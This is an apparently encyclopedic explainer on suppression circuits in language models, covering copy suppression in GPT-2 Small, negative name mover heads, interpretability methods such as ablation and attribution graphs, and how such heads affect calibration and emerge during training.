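# Suppression circuits in language models and their role in refusal, calibration and hedging

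## How a language model raises and lowers its candidate words

Suppression circuits are groups of components inside a language model that lower the score of a candidate word, the activity of another component, or the amount of information that travels from one place in the text to another. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow, have found such components in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and in more recent chat models. They matter for safety because a chat model's refusal of a harmful request, or its admission that it doesn't know something, may depend on one part of the model suppressing another. How far these behaviors depend on suppression is unsettled, partly because suppression is hard to tell apart from its opposite. A component that lowers one word's score produces exactly the same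 text as one that raises every other word's score by the same amount.

### From text to scores

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks. GPT-2's vocabulary holds 50,257 of them. For every token in the vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. If z(w) is the logit of token w, then

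p(w) = exp(z(w)) / Σ exp(z(v)),

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) uses the unfinished line "All's fair in love and" as an example. The proverb ends in "war", but partway through GPT-2 Small, "love" ranks high among the candidates because components in earlier layers predict that a word already in the text will appear again. For the model to predict "war", later layers have to lower "love" or raise "war" above it.

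At each token position, a language model carries a vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its own output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as the sum of the token's original embedding and the output of every layer so far. A later layer can therefore remove something from the stream only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the stream with that token's unembedding vector, which is fixed.

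Each logit is a sum because the stream is a sum. The logit of "love" after "and" is the sum of contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each MLP layer, and any of these can be negative. A normalisation step just before the readout rescales the whole stream, which multiplies every contribution by the same factor. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding to a word's logit multiplies its weight in the softmax. A contribution of −1.5 multiplies the weight of "love" by exp(−1.5), or about 0.22, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

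Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head computes a score for each position j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights a(i,j) that add up to 1, and writes

Σ a(i,j) · x(j) · W_OV,

where x(j) is the stream at position j and W_OV is a matrix belonging to the head. Elhage and colleagues separate two circuits here. The QK circuit (for query and key) sets where the head attends. The OV circuit (for output and value) sets what the head writes once it attends there. Suppose two heads at "and" both put nearly all their weight on "love". One has an OV circuit that turns "love" into a vector along the unembedding of "love", so it copies the word forward and raises it. The other has an OV circuit that yields the opposite vector, so it lowers the word. A map of where the heads attend would look the same for both.

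Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Each layer is made up of neurons (3,072 in GPT-2 Small). A neuron takes the dot product of the stream with its input weights and applies a nonlinear function to get its activation. It then multiplies its output weights by that activation and adds the result to the stream.

Geva and colleagues concluded that these neurons mostly promote tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they took the ten strongest neuron writes in each layer and scored their effect on particular tokens. When the model's eventual choice moved into the lead, the strong writes raised its score by 1.3 on average. When a leading candidate lost its place, they still raised its score by 0.1 on average, which suggests that it lost the lead more because other candidates rose than because its own score was lowered. The most negative writes, however, scored about −3.6.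 *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) refined this conclusion for the end of the network. In five GPT-2 Medium models trained from different random seeds, neurons that raise a coherent set of tokens become more common after the halfway point, and neurons that lower a set of tokens become much more numerous in the final layers. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports both kinds in the last layers of a newer model, OLMo-7B.

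Single neurons are often poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons. Researchers therefore also work with directions, which are vectors in the residual stream's space along which some property varies, and features, which are patterns of activation that track one interpretable thing. A feature, as the term is used here, becomes active when the stream lines up well enough with one vector, its encoder, and then writes another vector, its decoder.

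### Three kinds of suppression, and positive detection

In output suppression, a component writes to the residual stream in a way that lowers a particular token's logit at the readout. For example, an attention head can attend from "and" back to "love" and lower the logit of "love". This is called copy suppression when earlier layers predict the token and it already appears in the text.

Feature inhibition happens further upstream, between features. For example, one feature might respond to well-known proverbs and another might promote repeating the last noun. If the decoder of the proverb feature has a negative dot product with the encoder of the repetition feature, the proverb feature lowers the repetition feature's activation whenever the input would otherwise activate both. The repetition feature then promotes "love" less, though nothing suppresses the word directly.

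In attention inhibition, a signal lowers a head's attention to a position, so the head does not carry forward the information there. A copying head that would have attended to "love" now attends elsewhere. A well-studied case occurs when GPT-2 Small processes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Certain heads copy a name to the output, and another group, the S-Inhibition Heads, steers their attention away from the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, swapped the names so that the model favoured the wrong one, then put back only the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs from the original run. This restored the model's full preference for "Mary" over "John".

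In positive detection, by contrast, a feature becomes active because the input contains something, and its activity promotes the behaviour. For instance, a feature might recognise the opening of this proverb and raise "war". Real mechanisms often combine detection and suppression in sequence, as when a head detects a repeated word and then lowers it. So for a behaviour such as refusal, where researchers have found a single "refusal direction" with a large effect, it is useful to ask at each step whether a signal of harm raised refusal or whether something that normally suppresses refusal became inactive.

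### Why the output cannot settle the matter

Suppose a model has only three candidates for the next word after "All's fair in love and", with invented logits of 2 for "love", 1 for "war" and 0 for "peace". The same arithmetic applies to any set of candidates and logits.

| Case | Logits (love, war, peace) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| After lowering "love" by 1.5 | 0.5, 1, 0 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 |
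| After raising "war" and "peace" by 1.5 | 2, 2.5, 1.5 | 0.31, 0.51, 0.19 |

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The last two rows differ by exactly 1.5 in every logit, so the factor exp(1.5) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda likewise describe logits as having an arbitrary baseline. Because the probabilities are the same, no amount of generated text can distinguish the two cases.

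Subtracting the average logit to fix the baseline, as the widely used software library TransformerLens does by default, doesn't distinguish lowering "love" from raising the other words. Lowering "love" changes the logits by (−1.5, 0, 0), and raising the others changes them by (0, 1.5, 1.5). After subtracting the average from each change, both become (−1, 0.5, 0.5).

The size of a real vocabulary helps distinguish suppression from promotion. If a component lowers "love" by 1.5 and leaves the other 50,256 tokens unchanged, it is more natural to say that it suppresses "love" than that it raises every other token by the same amount. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* classifies neurons by the distribution of their effects over the whole vocabulary. A suppression neuron has almost no effect on most tokens and a strong negative effect on a few; one in GPT-2 Medium lowers tokens that contain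 an opening parenthesis. A prediction neuron has a strong positive effect on a few tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the skew or kurtosis used to measure the distribution's shape, so the classification doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. Some neurons are still hard to classify. One raises nearly every token that begins with a space and lowers nearly every token that doesn't, so whether it promotes or suppresses is a question of wording.

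### Reading the stream

The evidence therefore has to come from inside the model. The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the final readout to the residual stream partway through the model, skipping the remaining layers. McDougall and colleagues used it to see that "love" was a leading candidate before the late layers had run. The lens ranks the candidates at each layer, but it does not identify which component changed the ranking. It can also mislead in early layers, where the stream may hold information in a form the final readout was not fitted to.

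Direct logit attribution applies the same readout to one component's output instead of the whole stream, which gives that component's direct contribution to each logit. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) uses it on a model that fills in Sudoku-like grids, where it shows a nearly pure case of output suppression. Some attention heads specialise in particular rows, boxes or groups of columns. When a column already contains a digit, the head for that column's group lowers the digit's logit in every cell of the column and slightly raises it in the neighbouring columns.

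Direct logit attribution counts only what a component contributes directly to the logits, so it misses the component's effects through later layers. It also mistakes some components for suppressors. Elhage and colleagues had found hints that some heads and neurons clear old information from the residual stream by writing its negative, perhaps to make room. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) confirmed this in a four-layer model, where certain heads consistently erase what earlier heads wrote. An early head can then appear to promote "love" and a later one to suppress it, when the later head is only erasing temporary information that the early head wrote.

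Linear probes test whether a model's activations contain a particular kind of information. A researcher collects activations from many texts, labels them (say, by whether the next word repeats an earlier one), and trains a simple classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present and easy to extract, but the model may not use it.

### Changing the stream

Stronger claims require an intervention such as ablation, in which researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how the model's behavior changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider mean ablation slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either method can put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Later components may also compensate for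 the missing one, making it look less important than it was.

Activation patching is more selective. Researchers run the model on two texts that differ in a single respect, for example "All's fair in love and" and "All's fair in art and", and copy one component's state from one run into the other. The result reflects only the difference between the two texts, because components that handle English grammar, or proverbs in general, are common to both runs. Copying a state from the intact run into the altered one tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while copying from the altered run into the intact one tests whether the behaviour needs the original state.

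These two tests give different results wherever inhibition is involved. Suppose a behaviour appears only if a detector is active and an inhibitor is silent, and the altered text has switched the detector off and the inhibitor on. Restoring the detector alone doesn't bring the behaviour back, because the inhibitor still blocks it, so an experimenter who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the detector doesn't matter. The opposite test identifies both components, because changing either one breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this pattern as an AND gate. With an OR gate, the test of necessity misses both parts instead, because they are redundant and the behaviour survives a change to either one.

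In steering, researchers add a vector to the residual stream or multiply a feature's activation, then observe the model's output. This shows what a direction can do at the chosen strength, but not that the model uses the direction in ordinary operation. The strengths are also often unnatural. When Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) "inhibit" a group of features in *Circuit Tracing*, they commonly set each activation to minus its original value, whereas setting it to zero would be enough to remove the feature.

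### Features and attribution graphs

Finding features requires another tool, such as a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. A transcoder has the same structure but learns to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input, a contrast described in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). Because a transcoder stands in for the layer's computation, researchers can use multiplication to calculate how strongly one feature feeds the next. Neither tool makes a perfect copy. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model with their largest set of transcoder features, the resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on about half of a varied set of prompts.

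An attribution graph draws these connections for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the input tokens, the candidate outputs and "error nodes", which hold whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s→t) = activation of s × connection weight from s to t,

and the edges into a feature add up to its total input before the threshold. A negative edge is thus a candidate case of inhibition. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has basketball-related features with positive edges to the output "basketball" and negative edges to "football", so it displays promotion and output suppression side by side.

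The graphs describe the substitute model, so researchers have to check them by intervening in the real one. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature. This is good support for the graphs on average, but any particular edge could still be wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

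These graphs miss almost all attention inhibition. The method holds attention patterns fixed at the values they had on the prompt, so the graphs show what information moved but not why. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes this limitation as a trade-off for making the direct effects exact. If some signal had stopped a copying head from attending to "love", the graph for the proverb would contain no path from "love" through that head. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) begins to address this gap by explaining attention scores in terms of pairs of features and adding the result to the graphs. The website Neuronpedia now offers graphs with attention nodes for one small open model, Qwen3-1.7B.

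### When the sign depends on the method

A component can appear to suppress a word under one ablation method and promote it under another. Say a head contributes −0.5 to the logit of "love" in the proverb and −2 on average over a large dataset. Zero ablation removes the −0.5, so the logit rises by 0.5 and the head appears to suppress "love". Mean ablation replaces the −0.5 with −2, so the logit falls by 1.5 and the head appears to promote it. Both measurements are correct, but zero ablation compares the head's contribution with zero, while mean ablation compares it with the head's average.

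Zhang and Nanda found a real reversal of this sort in GPT-2 Small. Head 0.10, in the first layer, marks that a name has occurred twice, and earlier work had shown that this helps the model choose the other name. When they added random noise to the repeated name's embedding, the head appeared to hurt performance. When they instead replaced the name with a different one, the effect vanished. They suspect that the noise had disrupted the head's normal attention, so the experiment measured the head while it was malfunctioning.

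The choice of metric can hide suppression. In the same sentences, head 11.10 suppresses the correct name. Zhang and Nanda's altered text had already reduced that name's probability to 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03, however strong its effect. Their cut-off for an important head was a fall of 0.027, and head 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022. The difference between the two names' logits has no such floor, and the head stood out by that measure. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the same reason for looking at logits in multiple-choice questions. After softmax, a component that demotes an answer can look the same as one that does nothing, because both leave a probability near zero.

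A logit difference doesn't show which of its two logits changed. The gap between "war" and "love" widens whether "war" rises or "love" falls. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that indiscriminate damage to the model can also widen the gap, by lowering a wrong answer in which the model was confident, so they advise checking the individual logits as well. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the average change over all four options, which lets it detect components that help by lowering the wrong answers. However, this measure cannot distinguish those components from ones that raise the correct answer.

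### What would show real suppression

A drop in a token's probability is therefore weak evidence that anything suppressed it. A convincing case needs several kinds of evidence, and the weights are a good place to start. For output suppression, the component's output weights should point against the token's unembedding and have little effect on most of the vocabulary. For feature inhibition, the inhibitor's decoder should point against the other feature's encoder. For attention inhibition, the signal should lower the head's score for the relevant position. Weights don't depend on an ablation baseline, but they aren't sufficient evidence. In a dictionary of millions of features, many pairs have sizeable negative weights but are never active together, so the connection does nothing in practice.

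The component's activity should also depend on the prediction it suppresses. If a head suppresses "love", it should respond more strongly when earlier layers predict "love" more strongly, and stop responding when an experimenter removes that prediction. McDougall and colleagues' head passes this test. The suppression neurons in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* pass it more loosely, as they are active far more often when the actual next token is one of those they lower. The paper interprets this to mean that the neurons become active when such a token is plausible but not certain, and reduce the model's overconfidence in it.

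Finally, removing the component should raise whatever it was suppressing. The score for "love" should itself rise, not just gain on "war" because "war" has fallen. In the Sudoku-like model, mean ablation of one column head produced a gap of 1.43 logits in the columns the head is responsible for, against −0.17 in a control. This test distinguishes a suppressor from a positive detector, because removing a suppressor makes something absent or faint appear, while removing a detector weakens the behaviour it promotes. A component may still be a suppressor if removing it has no such effect, because a second suppressor may take over.

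### Features that never appear in the graph

Feature inhibition is even harder to observe because a successfully inhibited feature is inactive. Suppose the repetition feature receives +3 from the text and −4 from the proverb feature. Its total input is −1, below the threshold, so its activation is zero. A feature for French cookery receives no input from "All's fair in love and", so its activation is also zero. An attribution graph includes only active features, so it omits both, along with the negative edge that explains why the repetition feature is inactive. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source tool for building these graphs, also computes effects only from non-zero features.

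Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They restrict the graph to active features to keep it readable, since roughly a hundred are active at each token position, out of a dictionary that may hold 30 million. A researcher who already suspects that a silent feature is involved can add it by hand. Its input can still be analyzed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image generators, breaks down a feature's input before the threshold is applied, and the breakdown remains exact and informative when the feature is inactive. But it is hard to know which of the millions of features to inspect. To narrow the choice, Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts in pairs, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and kept every feature that was active on at least one of the two. Averaging over many prompts does not solve the problem, because researchers usually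 filter out meaningless connections by keeping pairs of features that are active together, and an inhibitor that fully suppresses its target is never active together with it.

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, propose searching for silenced features directly. They score a feature by how well the residual stream lines up with its encoder, how much negative input it receives from active features, and how often removing it changes the model's behaviour. They are right to try to separate features that nothing drives from features that other features hold down, but their measure of drive has a weakness. The residual stream already includes what the inhibitors wrote, so by their definition the repetition feature in the example has a drive of −1, not +3. They count a feature as suppressed only when its drive is positive, so they would miss this one. The score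 can catch features that inhibition has weakened or pushed just below the threshold. Catching those pushed far below it would require removing the inhibitors' contribution before judging whether the text was driving the feature.

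## Attention heads that lower words already in the text

Attention heads that lower a word's logit are easier to study than silenced features because they are active while they do it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found two such heads in GPT-2 Small by tracing how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Most of the heads involved help the model give the correct answer, "Mary", but these two lower that word's logit.

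### Choosing between two names

Each test sentence contains one name twice and another once, and the right next word is the name that occurs once, the indirect object. Wang and colleagues made the sentences by filling fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 Small ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

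They used path patching, which is activation patching restricted to chosen routes through the model, to find the heads responsible. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. They then replaced one head's output on the original sentence with its output on the copy, but only along routes that reach the logits without passing through another head. If the gap shrank, the head had been contributing to it directly. They then worked backwards from those heads to the heads that feed them, and assembled a circuit of 26 heads.

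The circuit starts at the second "John", where several heads attend back to the first "John", or to the word just after it, and encode that the name is a repeat and where it occurred before. Four S-Inhibition Heads then attend from the final word, "to", to the second "John" and copy this information to the final position. Their output changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads, which attend from "to" to the names in the sentence and copy those names. As a result, the Name Mover Heads attend much less to "John", and "Mary" gets 0.59 of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues computed what each would write if it attended to a single name. That name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

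So far the only suppression is attention inhibition, and no head has to lower the logit of "John". The inhibiting signal has two parts, one for the repeated name itself and one for its position. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in S-Inhibition outputs from altered sentences, in which one part or both pointed to the wrong name. The gap between the names then followed a simple sum:

gap ≈ 2.31 · P + 0.99 · T

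P is 1 when the position part is intact and −1 when it is reversed. T is 1 when the name part is intact, −1 when it is reversed, and 0 when it refers to an unrelated name. The position part has more than twice the effect of the name part. With both parts reversed, the measured gap was −3.16, so "John" led by almost as much as "Mary" had originally.

The mechanism depends on repetition, so a second mention of Mary can disrupt it. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", both names were repeated, and the model ranked the wrong name first in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence was about John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

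### Two heads that lower the right answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer and the second the head, both counted from zero) attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but their OV circuits have the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues named them Negative Name Mover Heads. When they repeated the copying test with the sign of the OV matrix flipped, the name ranked in the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The two heads make the model worse at this task. Removing head 10.7 from the isolated circuit, which already lacked head 11.10, widened the gap in favour of "Mary" from 3.13 to 4.07.

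It wasn't clear why training would produce such heads. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model to "hedge". A language model's training loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. If a head makes the model's guesses less confident, the loss it avoids when a guess is wrong could outweigh the loss it adds when a guess is right. The researchers also found that the negative heads lowered the score of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens, which contain no grammar or indirect objects, so the heads' function isn't specific to choosing between two names.

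Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had already found similar heads in larger models, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An induction head continues a sequence that the text has begun to repeat. After "Barack Obama … Barack", it attends to "Obama" and raises its logit. To count as an induction head, a head had to pass two tests on repeated random tokens. It had to attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one, and it had to raise the logit of the token it attended to. In models with more than 16 layers, a small number of heads passed the first test but scored negative on the second, meaning that they lowered the logit instead. Olsson and colleagues listed these heads among their unexplained curiosities, and later researchers called them anti-induction heads.

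The negative score is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems. To compute it, Olsson and colleagues subtracted the average logit, discarded every change below zero, and measured what share of the remaining increase went to the attended token. A score of −1 therefore means that the head raises only other tokens. The score would be the same whether the attended token fell sharply or hardly at all.

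McDougall and colleagues connected the two findings by scoring heads from several model families on both tasks. Among heads that lowered the expected token in both, the scores correlated strongly, and in GPT-2 Small, head 10.7 ranked first on each. The comparison leaves out heads that suppress in only one setting, so the correlation doesn't show that every negative head suppresses in both. But it makes a single explanation plausible for head 10.7. The random tokens and the sentences about Mary and John have little in common except that earlier parts of the model predict a token already in the text.

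### Copy suppression step by step

The proposed explanation of head 10.7 (L10H7) is copy suppression, which has three steps. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers first write a vector at "and" that points along the unembedding of "love". L10H7 then forms its query from the residual stream at "and", and this query best matches the key at "love", so the head attends there. Finally, the head writes a vector that points against the unembedding of "love".

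The head's direct effect on the logit is roughly

change in logit of "love" ≈ a("and", "love") · c("love"),

where a is the attention weight and c is the effect the head would have if it attended to "love" alone. If the head put 0.3 of its attention on "love" and c were −5 (both numbers are invented), the logit would fall by 1.5. In the three-candidate example from the previous section, that was enough to put "war" ahead. In a post accompanying the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report that GPT-2 Small without L10H7 does complete the line as "love and love".

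The same rule explains why L10H7 lowers "Mary". By layer 10, the name movers in layer 9 have begun to copy "Mary" to the output, so it is now a predicted token that the text already contains, and the head has no information that identifies this copy as correct.

In ordinary text, repeating an earlier word is often the wrong prediction. After "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", earlier layers predict another "Adobe", and the head lowers it in favour of "passwords". McDougall and colleagues sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head mattered most in OpenWebText, an open dataset resembling GPT-2's training text. In 80% of the sample, a token from the text was among the model's top ten candidates before the head ran, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten it lowered most.

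### Testing the weights

Examples alone can't establish a general rule, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the weights for every token in the vocabulary. The first test concerns what the head writes. It uses the matrix

W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E),

where W_E holds the token embeddings, MLP₀ is the first MLP layer, W_OV is the head's OV matrix and W_U holds the unembedding vectors. They included the first MLP layer because GPT-2 Small relies on its output, more than on the raw embedding, to represent which token is at a position. The result has 50,257 rows and 50,257 columns. Each column lists the changes the head would make to all the logits if it attended only to one particular token, and the diagonal entry is the change to that same token. This entry is c in the formula above.

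If the head suppresses the tokens it attends to, the diagonal entries should be among the most negative in their columns. For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative of the 50,257 in its column. On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most lowered in 78.24% of cases.

The second test concerns where the head attends, and it uses the matrix

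W_U · W_QK · MLP₀(W_E).

Each row of this matrix stands for a token the model is predicting, and each column for a token the head might attend to. Copy suppression requires the head to match a predicted token with an earlier occurrence of the same token, so the diagonal entry should be the largest in its row. This was true in 95.72% of rows, compared with about one row in 50,000 expected by chance.

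GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a head that matches any token with itself, whether or not the model predicts it, might also pass this test. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the representation of an input token in place of a predicted one. The diagonal entries stood out much less, whereas heads that detect duplicates showed the reverse pattern.

The tokens that L10H7 suppresses least are mostly function words such as "of", "that" and "the". An earlier "the" is little help in predicting whether "the" will come next, so the model may not be copying it, which would leave the head nothing to correct. The head also suppresses tokens related to the one it attends to. When it attends to "prisons" it may lower "prison" most, and attending to "keley", a fragment of "Berkeley", can lower the whole word. In 42% of cases the attended token was among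 the ten tokens lowered most but was not the first, and in 90% of those cases the first was a related form of the same word. McDougall and colleagues found that the head suppresses related forms more than the similarity of their vectors alone would predict.

### What the 76.9% figure measures

The researchers then measured how much of the head's actual effect their description of the weights accounts for, using an ablation that removes everything the head does except copy suppression. At each position, the ablation keeps the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly predicts there, and replaces the rest with averages. From what remains, it keeps only the part that points against the attended token's own unembedding. At "and", the ablated head can still lower "love" by attending to "love", but it can't raise any token or pass on other information.

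They then compared the model's predictions under this ablation with its normal predictions, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

KL(π ‖ π′) = Σ π(w) · log(π(w) / π′(w)).

Here π is the normal distribution over the next token, π′ is the distribution after the ablation, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Averaging over OpenWebText gives D_CS for the ablation that keeps only copy suppression and D_MA for one that replaces the head's direct contribution with its mean. The share of the effect preserved is

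1 − D_CS / D_MA = 76.9%.

If removing the head moves the predictions by 100 units, reducing it to copy suppression moves them by 23. Restricting only what the head writes preserves 81.1% of its effect, and restricting only which tokens it reads preserves 95.2%. Reducing the head to copy suppression preserves more of the effect, 88.1%, in the 1% of predictions that change most when the head is removed.

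That is an unusually thorough account of one component, but the number depends on the choice of measure and isn't the share of words on which the head suppresses a copy. McDougall and colleagues recovered 82% of the head's average effect on the loss, where helpful and harmful changes cancel, but only 45% when they counted the size of every change regardless of direction. KL divergence also gives little weight to tokens to which the model already assigns low probability, some of which the head affects.

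The scale also has no clear baseline for heads that don't perform copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues applied the same restrictions to every head in the last three layers. L10H7 scored highest, but the restrictions preserved over half the effect of many other heads. A score of 50% would therefore be poor evidence that a head performs copy suppression, and part of the 76.9% may reflect how lenient the procedure is.

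A more serious gap in the explanation is what makes the head act. The ablation uses the head's real attention weights for the tokens it keeps, so it doesn't test whether the explanation predicts how strongly the head attends to "love". McDougall and colleagues also computed that attention from the explanation, using only the part of the stream at "and" that points along the unembedding of "love", and this preserved 25% of the effect. Including related forms of each word and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised the figure to 61%. Something else in the stream evidently helps to set the head's attention. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, the name movers write this other signal along with the prediction, but nobody has worked out what it represents.

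McDougall and colleagues call this the main limitation of the project in their post. They had long believed that the predicted token's direction was the head's main input, because every experiment they had run was consistent with that. They found that the direction wasn't enough only when they intervened on it.

### Whether suppression improves calibration

The paper's abstract credits L10H7 with improving the model's calibration, the agreement between its confidence and how often it is right. There is a good theoretical reason to expect this of a head that lowers copies. Suppose the model gives a repeated word probability p, the word really does come next a fraction q of the time, and a head lowers its logit by δ. The average change in the loss is

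q · δ + log(1 − p + p · exp(−δ)).

The first term is the loss added by lowering the word when it was right. The second is negative, and it is the loss removed by raising the probabilities of the other candidates. For a small δ the sum is close to (q − p) · δ, so lowering the word reduces the average loss when the model gives it too high a probability. For example, if the model gives a repeated word a probability of 0.6 and the head lowers its logit by 1, the loss falls on average as long as the word comes next less than 48% of the time. When it does come next, the head raises the loss by about 0.52.

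McDougall and colleagues found that, on real text, L10H7 raised the loss almost as often as it lowered it. Most heads in the last three layers, not only suppressors, raise the loss on more than a quarter of predictions. L10H7 still lowers the loss on average, and half of its benefit comes from only 5% of predictions.

The average benefit is small, and the paper gives two inconsistent figures for it. Its plot of the average loss with various parts of the head's effect removed runs only from 3.030 to 3.044, so the benefit is at most about 0.01. According to a footnote, however, removing the head's direct effect raises the loss by more than 0.05. Without the head, the model would typically give the right token about 1% less probability by the first figure and about 5% less by the second.

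McDougall and colleagues also measured calibration more directly, using an overconfidence score that is 0 for a perfectly calibrated model and 1 for one that is always certain. They estimated how much each head's direct contribution changed this score. Most heads raised it, and L10H7 lowered it more than any other. L10H7 also stood out for spreading probability over more candidates. It does this by lowering particular words, while entropy neurons reduce confidence in everything at once.

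This evidence is suggestive but weak. The same appendix reports that removing L10H7's direct effect changes the model from overconfident to underconfident, but removing a head that reduces overconfidence should make the model more overconfident. Either this result or the claim that the head reduces overconfidence must have the direction reversed. Even if the head does reduce overconfidence, McDougall and colleagues accept that this could be a side effect of some other function.

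They offer three hypotheses about why training produces such heads. The first is that the heads exist to limit overconfidence. Once a model gives a token nearly all the probability, raising its logit further barely reduces the loss when the token is right but still increases the loss when it is wrong. The second is that earlier heads learn a crude rule, that a word in the text is likely to appear again, and negative heads correct it when it is wrong. The third applies only to models such as GPT-2 that use one matrix for embedding and unembedding. In those models, the current token's embedding directly raises that token's logit, and a later head might need to cancel this increase.

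The third hypothesis can't be the full explanation, because McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open models that uses separate matrices. All three hypotheses predict that the head wouldn't suppress function words, so those words don't help to decide between them. To test the second hypothesis, McDougall and colleagues suggested looking at copies of a model saved during training to see whether suppression appears when copying does.

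### Copying comes first in training

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, have since followed the name task through the training of Pythia models, which come with 154 saved checkpoints each. The models start near chance, then prefer the repeated name for a period, and only later learn to choose the other one. At its lowest point, after 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name first in only 31.7% of prompts, well below the 50% expected by chance. Its loss on ordinary text was still falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, so the usual measure of training progress did not reveal the problem.

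Dahiya and Blondin found the dip in all nine other runs of the 160M model that they examined, with an average low point of 27.7%. It also appeared with different names and sentence templates.

They attribute the dip to copying heads that develop before anything corrects them. At the low point, they selected heads whose output seemed to work against the right name, then tested the same heads on new names and templates. They replaced each head's output with its average over prompts in which neither name was repeated. In the 160M model, this raised the right name's logit relative to the wrong name's by 0.804, and the larger models improved by less. Averaging over many names matters because output from a single other sentence might have introduced a competing name and produced the same improvement.

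That experiment shows that the heads do harm, but not that they copy. To test for copying, Dahiya and Blondin substituted the other name for the repeated name only in what the heads read at its first mention. In every model they tested, the heads' support moved to the substituted name, as expected if the heads copy what they read.

In the finished 160M model, L8H9 is the head that does most to support the right name. It puts 0.934 of its attention on the second mention of the repeated name and strongly lowers that name's logit. At the low point in training, it put less than 0.01 of its attention on that mention and had almost no direct effect on the name's logit. A thousand steps later, as the model began to recover, its attention to that mention had reached 0.849.

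Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the head's late development was holding the model back. They took the head's four weight matrices from the finished model and put them into the same head at the low point, changing nothing else. The table shows their results for three model sizes. The gap is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's.

| Model | Head | Attention to second mention, low point → end of training | Gap at low point | Gap after transplant | Share of the way to the final gap |
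|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | L8H9 | 0.009 → 0.934 | −0.753 | +0.849 | 35.3% |
| Pythia 410M | L12H12 | 0.062 → 0.336 | −0.702 | +1.876 | 67.9% |
| Pythia 1B | L11H0 | 0.014 → 0.527 | −0.543 | +0.984 | 40.5% |

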